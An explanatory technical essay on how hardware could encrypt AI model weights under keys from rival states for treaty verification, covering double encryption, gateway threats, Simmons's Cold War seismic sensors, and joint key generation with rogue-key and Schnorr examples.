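# Verifiable encryption keys for AI hardware: how several parties can check that the correct keys are used

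## What the keys are for and who has to trust them

Several proposals for checking compliance with international AI agreements would have data-centre hardware encrypt the data it sends out, using keys from more than one party so that no party could read the data alone. This data is mainly model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The agreements are still hypothetical. One might cap the computing power used in a training run, and another might require tests for dangerous capabilities before a developer puts a model to use. Here, the Prover is the party whose hardware or data is being checked, and the Verifier is the party that wants assurance about the Prover's conduct. Both are usually states, but they could also be a company and its regulator.

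Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that states may refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can check that rivals do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. A state's model, training data and code would show whether it is complying, but these are what it least wants a rival to see. The Verifier also has secrets to protect. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that once a Prover has seen the questions, it can train its model to pass the test.

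One approach is to bring the model and the tests together in a facility that both sides have inspected and neither controls. But the model has to be sent there as a file. If the Prover keeps a readable copy on the way, it can start using the model before anyone has tested it, and it will still have the copy if the test result is bad. The encryption schemes are meant to prevent this.

### The cryptography in brief

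Encryption turns readable data, called plaintext, into ciphertext, which cannot be read without the right key. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Public-key encryption uses a matched pair of keys, so anyone can encrypt with the public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Because public-key encryption is slow, a machine protecting a large file normally generates a new symmetric key (the session key), encrypts the file with it, and uses the recipient's public key only to encrypt, or "wrap", the short session key.

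A hash is a short string that a one-way function computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. The Prover can therefore use a hash to commit to a file while keeping it secret. It gives the Verifier the hash, and if it later reveals the file, the Verifier hashes the file and checks that the hashes match. If an outsider could guess the data, the Prover adds a random value before hashing, since otherwise the Verifier could test its guesses against the hash. A signature uses a key pair the other way round from encryption. The owner, which can be a person or a machine, applies the private key to the hash of a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since.

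A public key is only a long number, so inspecting it doesn't show who holds the matching private key or how many copies of that private key exist. Most of the difficulty in the schemes below comes from this.

### Enforced encryption and double encryption

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes "enforced encryption of outbound data". Hardware would guarantee to both sides that certain data, such as model weights, leaves only when encrypted under specific keys. The report compares this to replacing armed couriers and a briefcase with something cheap that scales.

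The mechanism needs at least one key that the parties can verify and a way to recognise which outgoing data to encrypt. Harack and colleagues say the hardware would have to let the various parties confirm that it will use the correct keys, but they do not design a way to do this. In a footnote, they suggest a parallel mechanism, which they call hypothetical, that would prove after the fact that a given key encrypted a given piece of data.

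They see two ways to build the enforcement. The first is confidential computing, a feature of recent processors that runs a program in a sealed area the machine's operator cannot read, and lets outsiders check which program is running. The Prover and the Verifier could both review a program that encrypts the right data under the right keys, then confirm that the hardware is running it. The second, more speculative way is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and an openly designed "guarantee processor" that all the chip's traffic must pass through. That processor could require weights to be encrypted before they leave the device, possibly so that only certain other devices could decrypt them.

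Double encryption is a variant with two or more keys, at least one from the Prover and one from the Verifier. Each party knows that its own key helps lock the file, so it has some assurance that the other cannot open it alone. The file stays closed until it reaches the neutral centre, and after the tests the Verifier can hand over its key so that the Prover can open its own copy. Harack and colleagues also see a political use for the Verifier's key. The Prover has paid for the model and wants it, so if the Verifier withholds the key while results look inconsistent, the Prover has a reason to resolve the problem quickly. If the agreement collapses at that point, the Prover presumably has to train the model again.

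They leave the construction open. In a simple version, the gateway picks a session key K, encrypts the file with K, wraps K under the Prover's public key, and then wraps the result again under the Verifier's:

Enc_V(Enc_P(K))

Opening the file takes both private keys, the Verifier's first, because the gateway nests the two wrappings of K. If it instead wrapped K separately for the Prover and the Verifier, it would still have used both agreed keys, but either party could open the file alone.

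A large model runs on many chips, so Harack and colleagues expect enforcement to happen at the level of the pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together, perhaps in a specialised gateway machine. They also describe a version for the whole data centre, called the cryptographic boundary. Gateways at the edge of the building hold keys from both sides, use both to encrypt everything that leaves, and decrypt everything that enters. Copying an output file then does no harm, because the copy is also unreadable. Some stricter variants encrypt at the pod and again at the building's edge, which requires at least four decryption keys. Others add a set of keys from a neutral party.

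The gateway needs only public keys to encrypt outgoing data. A thief gains nothing by copying these, so the danger is that someone swaps one for another. Decrypting incoming data requires secret keys. Harack and colleagues want each party to keep control of its own private keys, but it is not obvious how that would work if a gateway in the Prover's building decrypts all arriving traffic. Using a separate key pair for each direction would at least keep a break-in at the gateway from exposing files that have already left.

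### Keys for data, for devices and for approval

Such a system has other keys besides the ones that encrypt the file, and the proposals are hard to follow for a reader who confuses them.

Data keys encrypt and decrypt data, and they determine who can read the checkpoint. They include the parties' public and private keys and the session key.

A device identity key is stored inside a chip, which uses it to sign statements about itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), drawing on work by RAND, describes NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, as relying on keys fused onto it at manufacture when it checks its startup software and reports to outsiders. An identity key lets a remote party trust that a report about the data keys comes from the real gateway, but it does not decrypt weights.

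Approval keys authorise changes. Under the flexHEG proposal, the rules a device enforces could change only through software updates signed by certain important states or by a large majority of the participants. Petrie and colleagues add that a device might have to install an update about every three months or stop working. Anyone who controls enough approval keys can change how the gateway uses all the other keys.

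Harack and colleagues suggest that the software generate a separate key pair for each job, rather than encrypt data with the device's identity key. In part of their wider scheme, the Prover later has to reveal the keys that encrypted its internal traffic, so that the neutral centre can match recorded ciphertext to the plaintext. If the identity key had encrypted that traffic, the Prover would have to reveal the secret on which all the device's signed statements depend.

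### A checkpoint's journey

Suppose that State P has trained a model in a data centre on its own territory and saved the weights as a one-terabyte checkpoint. Under an agreement with State V, the checkpoint has to pass tests in a neutral verification centre before P may use the model. V must be sure that P cannot use it sooner, and P must be sure that V never obtains the weights. Both rely on the same gateway. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives 100 gigabits per second as a typical bandwidth for a link at a data centre's edge. At that rate, the whole checkpoint could leave the data centre in about 80 seconds.

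A wrong key could defeat the purpose at six points along the way.

1. On the chips. The weights lie in pieces across the memory of many chips, and the pieces travel over the internal network to the gateway. If P's software first encrypts them under a key that only P knows, the gateway receives what looks like random data. It may not recognise the pieces as weights, and may let them through as ordinary traffic.

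2. In the gateway's key store. The gateway holds one public key for P and one for V. If P has put a key of its own in V's place, the gateway encrypts twice, exactly as agreed, and P can open both layers at once. The reverse swap would hand the model to V.

3. In the choice of session key. The gateway has to pick K at random and then forget it. If P can predict K, or get a copy of it out of the machine, P can decrypt the terabyte directly and needs neither private key.

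4. In the gateway's identity. V is far away and relies on a signed statement about which keys the gateway has loaded. If P has a copy of the identity key, an ordinary computer can sign a perfect statement while some other machine handles the file.

5. In the gateway's software. Inspectors from both sides may have approved the program, but an update can replace it. If P alone can sign updates, P can install a version that skips V's layer.

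6. At the centre. The test machine has to read the weights, so each party must send it a decryption key. For deliveries of this sort Harack and colleagues suggest encrypting the decryption key under the public key of the exact machine that will do the examining. If that public key really belongs to a machine under P's control, V has sent its key to P.

P could also cheat with the correct keys by submitting a weaker model for testing and keeping the real one. A commitment helps here. The gateway hashes the plaintext before encrypting it, and the centre hashes the decrypted file and compares the two hashes. A match confirms that the centre tested the same file that left the building. Checking whether that file was the model P trained requires evidence about the training run, which encryption keys cannot provide.

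The weights also remain readable inside P's data centre, because the chips have to read them to compute. Under a full cryptographic boundary, P could run the model there but couldn't read the answers outside, since those would also leave encrypted under both keys. A gateway that encrypts only weights would let the answers out unencrypted, so V would need some other check on what the chips are doing. V's bargaining power also depends on whether the answers are encrypted, because withholding a key gives V little leverage if P can still use the weights in its own data centre.

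### Limits of the scheme

Harack and colleagues are fairly open about the mechanism's limits. A data centre that serves customers has to send out readable model responses, so the gateway in this design must tell them apart from weights. Encrypting all outgoing data would avoid this problem and make the guarantee more credible. It could also reduce efficiency considerably, and it would prevent the same site from answering the public's queries unless the parties agreed on an exception.

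Harack and colleagues also expect encryption to slow every transfer somewhat, and substantially in certain circumstances. When they wrote, most AI hardware could not encrypt traffic on its fastest internal links, though they noted that NVIDIA's next products would change this. The mechanism is only as secure as the confidential computing or flexHEG device it relies on.

The most serious limit is that data can leave by other routes. A model's answers carry information about its weights, and an outsider can reconstruct parts of the model by querying it many times. An operator who controls the data centre can leak more by hiding pieces of the weights in the answers, or in details that look like noise, such as the last digits of a timestamp. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a checker later replays the model's outputs to see whether they are genuine, but that about 0.1 bits per token (a word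 or a piece of one) can still be hidden because the arithmetic is not perfectly reproducible. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

This estimate is a worst case that assumes every chip is fully busy and the cheater controls all the outputs. Cankaya and colleagues expect exactly reproducible computation to shrink the channel greatly. But the file in the estimate is the size of P's checkpoint, and none of it passes through the encryption step. If a site also serves customers, correct keys on the main exit would delay a determined Prover by only days unless there is a separate check on the answers.

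### The case for keeping the data inside

Some designs would avoid sending the file out at all. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes one in which confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. Devices on the network cables hash the traffic, and the Verifier receives only the signed hashes. Later it picks a random sample, and the Prover has to bring the matching plaintext into an isolated room for checking.

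Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial chip vendor to resist foreign governments or its own, and so wants no digital component that both sides must trust. A double-encrypting gateway is hard to build without such a component, because a processor somewhere in it handles the plaintext and the session key together, and both sides have to trust that processor to work correctly.

Hashing and sampling deter cheating because a state that wants to cheat in secret fails if it is caught once, and even a modest sample can catch it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would expose misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence. This suits a rule about millions of routine computations better than it suits V, who is worried about a single file. Discovering a leak a month later does not take the model away from P. If the checkpoint has to be moved before it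 is tested, only encryption protects V. V may not need encryption if the tests can be run where the checkpoint already is, though it still has to know that nothing beyond the test results gets out.

Designs that rely on hashing can also involve keys. If a data centre encrypts its internal links, the gateway in Cankaya and colleagues' design would hash the ciphertext, and the Prover would store the session keys for later checks. They note that a Prover who chose those keys alone could hide messages in them, and suggest that the two parties generate the keys jointly.

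### What exists today

Confidential computing, the main technology needed, is already sold commercially and is available on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Everyday use is more limited. *Beyond Training* (2026) found public documentation of the feature for NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips, but none of the four AI vendors it examined offered it through their programming interfaces.

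Confidential computing may not withstand an attack by a state. Harack and colleagues note that NVIDIA did not intend the Hopper version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and State P can access the hardware whenever it likes in a data centre on its own soil. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but that relying on it to withstand a serious American or Chinese attempt to break it might be foolhardy.

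The rest exists only on paper or in early prototypes. Nobody appears to have built a gateway that encrypts AI weights under keys from two rival parties and lets both confirm which keys it uses. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of flexHEG is feasible, but expect that the necessary physical security could take several years to achieve. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a hashing gateway and simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second. At that speed, P's checkpoint would take more than two days to pass through, but they expect real hardware to run at full line speed. Harack and colleagues think construction of the neutral centre could plausibly begin at once, but the security problems it must overcome have no publicly known robust solution.

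The closest thing to a field trial is a planned 18-month project described in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The project would fit two servers, containing 16 H100 chips in total, with prototype monitoring hardware, and an independent team would then attack the system. The hardware includes a programmable network device that would restrict traffic and commit to records about it, but the plan does not list encrypting weights under two parties' keys as one of the device's functions. Lucid Computing does not consider the system treaty-grade and regards scaling from two servers to a hundred thousand chips as an unsolved problem.

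## What makes a key the correct one: the requirements

The six dangers on the checkpoint's journey come from different faults, and a check that catches one can miss the others. For example, a signed statement that the gateway has loaded V's public key doesn't show how the gateway picks its session keys. Checking that the correct key is used therefore means checking several separate requirements, and which ones matter most to each party depends on who might cheat that party.

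### The adversaries and their aims

Ordinary network security deals mostly with intruders, but Campbell, Craft and Snyder point out in *Remote Monitoring Architectures* (1997) that the adversary in treaty monitoring is a legitimate user of the system. Double encryption has the same problem, because P and V both hold genuine keys, know the design and have a right to use the gateway.

If P cheats, its main aim is to read the checkpoint before anyone has tested it. P may also want to have the centre test a harmless model instead of the real one or, once caught, to claim that V forged the evidence. If V cheats, its main aim would be to get the weights. V could also use equipment it has installed in P's building to send out other secrets, or falsely accuse P of a breach.

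Two other organisations supply no key but can undermine the scheme. The chip maker designs the gateway's processor and may put the first secret into it. It may have no interest in P's model, but its home government might, and that government could be V. The facility operator runs the building that houses the gateway. In the example it works under P's laws, so V has to assume it will help P. An outside thief, perhaps a third state, could also exploit any weakness the others leave. Harack and colleagues write that nobody believes any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking capabilities.

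In *Part II* of a series on flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne (2025) distinguish covert adversaries from overt ones. A covert adversary has to stay hidden, so an enclosure that shows signs of tampering may be enough to deter it. An overt adversary doesn't mind being seen, so stopping it takes an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in. If P has decided to leave the agreement, it can openly break into the gateway and take whatever keys it finds. V would see the broken seals, but P would already have the model. The gateway therefore has to erase its secrets before an attacker can reach them.

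### Nine requirements

In the table, the Prover and Verifier columns list the harm each party would risk if a requirement failed. The other two columns list what the chip maker and the operator must contribute or could spoil. K is the session key that encrypts the file.

| Requirement | Prover (P) | Verifier (V) | Chip maker | Facility operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin: each key came from the party named as its owner | V could supply both keys and read the weights | P could supply both keys and skip the tests | Gives the gateway an identity, so that each party can send its key to the right machine | Could swap a key during installation |
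| Unpredictability: nobody can guess the key, even knowing how and when the machine made it | V or a thief could guess K | P could guess K and would then need no private key | Builds the random number generator and could weaken it | Could disturb the generator, for example by restarting the machine at a chosen moment |
| No copies: only the owner has each private key, and nobody keeps K | V or a thief could collect what it needs to open the file | P could remove V's layer before the tests | Could keep a record of secrets it puts into chips | Could extract keys from hardware in its care |
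| Exclusive use: the gateway encrypts with the agreed keys and no others | The gateway could wrap an extra copy of K for V | The gateway could wrap an extra copy of K for P | Could change the gateway's lowest-level software | Could load a different program |
| Full coverage: all the data named in the agreement passes through this encryption | A rule that caught too much could stop P from serving customers | Weights could leave by another cable, or disguised as other data | Could leave an undocumented port | Has to show that the building has no other exit |
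| Single opening: the ciphertext opens validly under one key only | V could claim that P had hidden a second model in the file | P could open a harmless model at the centre and the real one at home | Has to support an encryption method with this property | No direct part |
| No hidden message: the output carries nothing besides the encrypted data | V's equipment could send out P's other secrets | The gateway could slip K to P | Could build in a hidden signal | Its other customers' data could leak |
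| Proof for outsiders: the evidence would convince someone who trusts neither party | P could not answer a false accusation | V could not support a true one | Has to publish what outsiders need to check the chip's signatures | Has to keep records that both parties accept |
| Replacement and recovery: the parties can retire a stolen key and survive the loss of one | P could lose a model it has paid for | V would have to go on relying on a key that P has stolen | Has to supply repairs and updates that preserve the other guarantees | Has to replace failed machines without halting the site |

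With nested wrapping, neither party depends much on the quality of the other's key pair. If V chooses a weak key, P's layer still keeps V out, although a thief has one fewer layer to break. P's larger worry is that V might lose its private key, because P could then never open its own model. Both parties depend equally on K, which neither of them chooses.

Exclusive use and single opening are easy to confuse. Exclusive use is a rule about what the gateway does, and an extra wrapped copy of K would break it. Single opening is a property of the encryption method, and some common methods lack it. With those methods, a dishonest sender can prepare one ciphertext that decrypts to two different files under two different keys, and the recipient's software accepts both.

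Some of the requirements also conflict, so a design can't simply maximise each one in turn. A backup protects P against losing its model, but whoever keeps the backup becomes another target. Encryption needs random values, but these are a good place to hide a message, because an observer can't tell a hidden message from a random value.

### Why the right public key is not enough

Even when the gateway wraps K under the right public keys, anyone who has K can open the file without either private key. A typical session key has 256 bits, so there are 2^256 possible keys, far too many to try. But a computer usually produces its random numbers by running a fixed procedure on a starting value called a seed. If the seed has only 32 bits, the gateway can produce only 2^32 different keys, or about 4.3 billion, however long each one is. P can run the procedure on every seed and test each resulting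 key on the first few bytes of the encrypted file, which should decrypt to the start of a checkpoint's standard header. At ten million keys a second, this would take about seven minutes.

The neutral centre would not notice, because it would unwrap K with both private keys and open the file as usual. Statistical tests on K wouldn't reveal the problem, since a well-designed procedure gives random-looking output even from a tiny seed. V needs evidence about the hardware and software that generated K, which the finished file doesn't contain.

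Leaking K would do the same damage. A one-terabyte checkpoint is about 31 billion times as long as K, so a channel far too narrow for the weights can still carry the key. A gateway that hid one bit of K in the timing of each of 256 packets would have exposed the whole checkpoint.

Petrie and Aarne specify that flexHEG's guarantee processor should have a secure random number generator and that its encryption should not reveal secrets through timing or power use. V would have to confirm both properties in the particular gateway that handled the checkpoint.

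### Simmons's treaty sensors

Arms control has faced a related problem. In the early 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, was developing seismic stations for use on Soviet soil, to detect explosions that a proposed treaty would ban. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, called the Soviet Union the host and the United States the monitor. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes the physical protection as fairly straightforward. The sensors went into a steel tube in a drill hole, and concrete filled the rest of the hole. The assembly was so solid that the seismometers would probably register any tampering. It was harder to make sure that the data could be trusted after it left the hole.

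Simmons sets out two requirements in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*. The host had to be able to read every message, since otherwise the Americans could have used the station to send home something other than seismic data. The Americans had to be sure that the host could not forge a message. The American military's usual method could not satisfy both requirements because it relied on encrypting the message. The sender and receiver held matching secret codes in sealed packets. The sender attached the code to the message and encrypted the two together, since otherwise an enemy could have cut the code off a real message and attached it to a false one.

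In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its data unencrypted and add a short code, calculated from the whole message with a secret key. The host could read the data at once but could not forge any, because an altered message would need a different code and the host lacked the key. But the code looked like noise to the host and might have contained a hidden message. The monitor therefore handed over the key afterwards, and the host recalculated the code. If the result matched, the host could be satisfied that the code hid nothing. To cheat, the monitor would have needed a key that turned the real data into a code with a chosen secret meaning. Simmons points out that finding one is the same hard problem that stopped the host from forging messages.

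Once the host had a key, it could forge messages under that key, so the monitor had to switch to a new one. If the monitor used a new key for each block of data, the host's wait for each key could shrink to little more than the time of a satellite round trip. But during each wait, the host was at greater risk of being deceived than the monitor was.

Public-key cryptography, which researchers first discussed openly several years later, removed the wait. The station would hold a private key known only to the Americans and destroy it if anyone tampered with the package. It would use this key to sign, in today's terms, the data together with the station number, date and message number. The Soviets could use the matching public key to read and check each message in real time, and could hold it in a buffer until they had done so, but they could not produce a valid message themselves.

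The Americans could now be certain that a message was real, but they could not prove it to anyone else. They knew the private key, so the host could dismiss an incriminating record as an American forgery. This was a serious problem if the United States wanted to persuade its allies or the United Nations that the host had violated the treaty, but not if its only response would be to withdraw from the treaty.

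Sandia considered having the host, the monitor and an arbiter each contribute part of the private key, so that none of them would know the complete key. One way was to combine three independent keys bit by bit. The logic was sound, but Simmons reports that practical difficulties over trust in the equipment ruled it out. Someone has to build the device that combines the parts, and the others have to trust that it doesn't keep a copy of the complete key.

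In the final design, each of three parties built a device with a private key that only it knew, and each device processed the previous one's output. Everyone had all the public keys. A forger would need every private key, so the monitor could no longer fabricate a record alone. If the host published its own key to cast doubt on the records, the other two layers would still protect them. Even if all the other parties conspired against the monitor, it would know which messages were real, although it could no longer convince outsiders. Simmons's 1988 survey, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, concludes that each participant need trust only the part of the system that it contributed.

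Anderson describes another safeguard against disavowal. One side might reject a signed message by saying that the official in charge of the key had defected and forged the message. The package therefore had to generate its keys internally, after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever held them.

### What carries over to encrypted weights

The row of devices could in principle work for encryption too. P's device would first encrypt the weights under P's key. V's device would receive only P's ciphertext and add V's layer of encryption. P would not have to trust V's device with the plaintext, and V would not have to trust P's device at all, provided that nothing could leave without passing through V's device. This would avoid the single processor that both sides must trust, which Cankaya objects to. V's device would still have to keep its own session key secret while in P's building.

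It would also be unable to see what it was encrypting, so it could not tell weights from answers to customers and would have to encrypt everything. It could not hash the plaintext to let the centre recognise the file later. It could hash P's ciphertext instead, but that hash would identify one particular model only if the ciphertext opened under a single key. The single-opening requirement matters a great deal in this design because P controls the inner layer and has a motive to prepare a ciphertext that decrypts to different plaintexts under two different keys.

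Simmons's main protection against hidden messages was that the host could read everything the station sent. That protection does not carry over, because V must not read the weights and P must not be able to read them yet, so neither can inspect the output. Hidden messages were already a serious problem when the data was open, since Simmons later found that digital signatures can themselves carry them, as he recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998).

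It is also harder to prove anything to outsiders. In Simmons's scheme an arbiter could look at the seismic record, but an arbiter would have to judge a checkpoint from hashes, signatures and statements about the keys, without seeing the model. The neutral centre needs both secrecy for classified data and proof that a party sent or received it. When Campbell and colleagues classified monitoring systems, they assumed that nobody would need this combination, because a host would never share classified data with anyone.

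The amount of data also matters. Anderson puts the seismic traffic at around 100 million bits a day, which a 100-gigabit link carries in a thousandth of a second. At that volume a station could apply slow public-key operations to everything it sent, and Simmons's final design had no session key. A gateway handling terabytes can't do this, so it needs a session key K, which could be predictable or leaked.

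Key theft also affects the two systems differently. When someone steals a signing key, the parties can stop trusting new messages signed with it and install a replacement. Replacing a stolen decryption key protects only future files, because the stolen key can still decrypt any remaining copy of the old ciphertext.

In one Cold War method for finding hidden functions, one side builds several identical devices and the other picks some at random to take apart. Harack and colleagues explain that this works poorly for advanced chips because they know of no way to prove that two such chips are identical, so a clean sample does not guarantee that the chip left in use is clean. They add that sampling helps when a cheat would have to alter many devices, but not when one altered device is enough, and a gateway may well be that one device. Suppose P has altered one gateway out of ten and dismantling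 always exposes the change. If V takes nine apart, there is still a 10% chance that the remaining gateway is the altered one. A P that wanted to avoid exposure would probably not take that risk, but an overt adversary might.

### The flexHEG design goals

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for flexHEG, and several overlap with the nine requirements. They wrote the list for devices that enforce many kinds of rules, so it covers keys from named parties in less detail.

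The goal of confidential and authenticated communication between flexHEG devices is meant to stop anyone from evading the rules by listening in on the network, and to let devices cooperate on jobs that use many chips. This would help protect the pieces of a checkpoint as they travel from the chips to the gateway, but it doesn't specify whose keys should encrypt the file when it leaves the building. A separate goal, confidential storage, is partly meant to prevent anyone from using a stolen key to fake a device's statements, which covers part of the no-copies requirement.

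The update goal covers the signed approvals that a device needs before it changes its rules. Different kinds of update could need different approvals, and an update could also change the rules for approving later ones. Allowing updates to change the approval rules is risky for double encryption, because a majority that can approve updates without V can first remove V's say over the gateway's software and then remove V's key. Any change to how the gateway handles keys would presumably need the consent of both P and V, whatever the rule for other updates.

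*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an earlier flexHEG paper, addresses the opposite abuse, in which the approving states force ever stricter rules on a chip's owner. It suggests that every chip could always be allowed to return to a permanently approved basic version, which might only limit how many chips can work together. This would generally be a sensible protection for P, but here it would let P switch off the encryption. The basic version would therefore have to include the encryption rule, or the gateway would have to erase its keys and alert V before going back.

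Two of the goals are to have no backdoors for secret surveillance or control, and no flaws planted to help insiders evade the rules. A random number generator with a small seed would be such a flaw. To build confidence, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using processors from several manufacturers and checking that their outputs agree. Comparing outputs works for calculations with one right answer, but it doesn't work directly for choosing K, because independent random generators should produce different values. The processors would instead have to combine their random values so that one honest contribution was enough to make the result unpredictable.

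Third-party checking is meant to let outsiders verify that the system operates as expected. Simmons's arbiters needed more, because they had to judge whether a particular message was real after one side had denied it. The equivalent here would be proof that a specific file left under the agreed keys. An audit of the gateway's design would support that proof but could not replace it, because a sound design doesn't establish how a particular machine handled that file.

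None of the 25 goals covers recovering a lost key, although the tamper protection makes a loss more likely. In the 2024 design, when an enclosure detects tampering, it wipes the secrets on its chips and permanently disables the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare, mainly to avoid disruption. But if a gateway held the only copy of a key for decrypting incoming files, a false alarm could make every file encrypted to that key unreadable.

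## Supplying keys from one party, two parties or many

The parties can supply the gateway's keys in four main ways. Their choice determines who can open the file, whether losing one key makes it permanently unreadable, and how much each party can check without relying on the other. In the formulas below, M is the checkpoint, K is the session key that encrypts it, and Enc_P(K) is K wrapped under P's public key.

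### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement uses a single key. The gateway encrypts M with K and sends Enc_P(K) along with the file. This protects the file from thieves but does not help V, because P can decrypt it immediately. Encrypting K for V instead would give V the model. A single key is suitable only if it belongs to someone both sides trust, such as the neutral centre.

Elections raise a similar problem, since ballots have to stay sealed until an agreed moment and no official should be able to open them alone. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, describes how Estonia's internet voting system has long relied on one key, held in a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module. The votes are no longer secret if someone extracts the key, and nobody can count them if the device fails and there is no backup.

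With layered keys, each side adds a layer of encryption using its own key. The layers can go on the data itself, E_V(E_P(M)), as in the row of devices adapted from Simmons's design. Each side then relies only on its own keys, but the equipment has to process every byte twice. Alternatively, the equipment can encrypt the data once with a key K and apply the two layers only to K, Enc_V(Enc_P(K)). This takes less processing, but both sides then depend on the same K.

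The order of the layers affects what each party can test. V can remove the outer layer by itself, and a built-in check will fail if the gateway used some other key. V is then left with Enc_P(K), which it can't read. P can't test its own layer until V has removed the outer one. The gateway could instead pick a random value A, compute the bitwise XOR B = K ⊕ A, and wrap A for P and B for V. Each party could then test its own package, and neither package alone would reveal anything about K.

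A combined session key takes the choice of K away from the gateway. P and V each generate a secret 256-bit value, r_P and r_V, and deliver it to the gateway, which computes

K = H(r_P, r_V, file number)

where H is a hash function. V can produce its value by rolling dice if it likes. As long as r_V is random and secret, P can't predict K, even if the gateway's own random number generator is worthless. This arrangement also leaves evidence that a randomly chosen K does not. The neutral centre can recompute K from the two values and try it on the file. If the file opens, the gateway used the agreed K, provided that the ciphertext can open under only one key.

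Hashing the two values is safer than computing r_P ⊕ r_V. With XOR, if P copied V's encrypted message and submitted it as its own, the two values would cancel out, and P would know that K was zero without learning r_V. The parties also need fresh values for each file, because anyone who has both values can compute K for every file number.

The last arrangement uses a threshold key, with one public key Y and n holders who each have a share of the matching private key. The gateway sends Enc_Y(K), and any t holders can unwrap K together.

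| Arrangement | What goes out with the file | What P can check alone | What V can check alone | If one key is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single key (P's) | Enc_P(K) | Its private key opens the file | Nothing that protects it from P | The file is unreadable without a backup |
| Layered keys | Enc_V(Enc_P(K)) | Its own key pair is sound | Its own key pair is sound, and the outer layer opens with it | The file is unreadable without a backup |
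| Combined session key | No wrapped key | r_P is random and secret | r_V is random and secret | The file is unreadable without a backup |
| Threshold key | Enc_Y(K) | Its share is valid and its contribution is part of Y | The same, if V is a holder | The file still opens if t holders remain |

Layered keys or a combined session key suit two rivals best, because both give each side a veto. The combined key better addresses V's worry that P can predict K, while layered keys better address distrust of the hardware, since each side can build its own equipment.

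In a larger group of states, requiring every state's key would let any member block the tests, or make the file unreadable by losing its key. A threshold key avoids this, but if any five of nine states can open a file, five states other than the Prover (P) can read P's model. P would therefore want to add its own layer of encryption around the group's, as in Enc_P(Enc_Y(K)), with the Verifiers sharing Y.

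If the group has a neutral member N, then P, V and N could split a key so that any two of them can use it. They could still open the file if one share were lost, but N could also open it with either rival, so each rival has to trust N not to side with the other. If they don't, N can add a third layer instead, which adds one more key that someone might lose. Who should hold the shares is partly a political question, covered in a later section.

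### Generating a joint key

The joint public keys used in elections depend on a calculation that is easy in one direction only. Everyone agrees on a large prime p and a number g. Raising g to a secret power x and keeping the remainder after division by p is quick, but finding x from the result is infeasible when the numbers are large enough. This reverse problem is the discrete logarithm. The secret x is the private key, and g^x is the public key. If P and V each make a key pair, anyone can multiply the public halves:

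Y = Y_P × Y_V = g^(x_P + x_V)

The matching private key is x_P + x_V. Nobody has to calculate this sum, because each party can apply its own part separately. According to Benaloh and colleagues, the Helios, Belenios and Swiss voting systems make keys this way, and the code can fit in a dozen lines of Python.

But the party that publishes its public key last can cheat, using what cryptographers call a rogue-key attack. Take g = 2 and p = 23, so that every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. V's private key is 4, and V publishes 2^4 = 16. P waits for this and then decides that the joint private key should be 2, which makes the joint public key 2^2 = 4. P publishes 6 as its own public key, because 16 × 6 = 96, which leaves a remainder of 4. V multiplies the two public keys, gets 4 and sees nothing wrong, but P can decrypt everything alone because it knows the joint private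 key.

A safer procedure has four steps.

1. Commit. Each party makes a key pair and publishes a hash of its name, its public key and a random value.
2. Reveal. Once both hashes are out, each party publishes its public key and random value, and the other checks them against the hash.
3. Combine. Both parties multiply the public keys and compare their results.
4. Prove possession. Each party proves that it knows the private key behind the public key it published.

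The commitment stops P from choosing 6 after it has seen 16. The proof also stops the attack, because P got 6 by division and, with full-sized numbers, wouldn't know which power of g its own public key is. Benaloh and colleagues describe commitments and proofs as alternative remedies, but both take little enough computation to use together.

The usual proof is Schnorr's. To show that it knows the secret 4 behind its public key 16, V picks a random number, say 6, and publishes 2^6 = 18. It then receives an unpredictable challenge, say 3, and answers with 6 + 3 × 4 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. P checks that 2^7 equals 18 × 16^3, and both equal 13. If V didn't know the 4, it could prepare a valid answer only by guessing the challenge in advance. The random 6 keeps the answer from revealing the 4. In practice, the challenge is usually a hash of the published values, so V can produce the whole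 proof without waiting for P.

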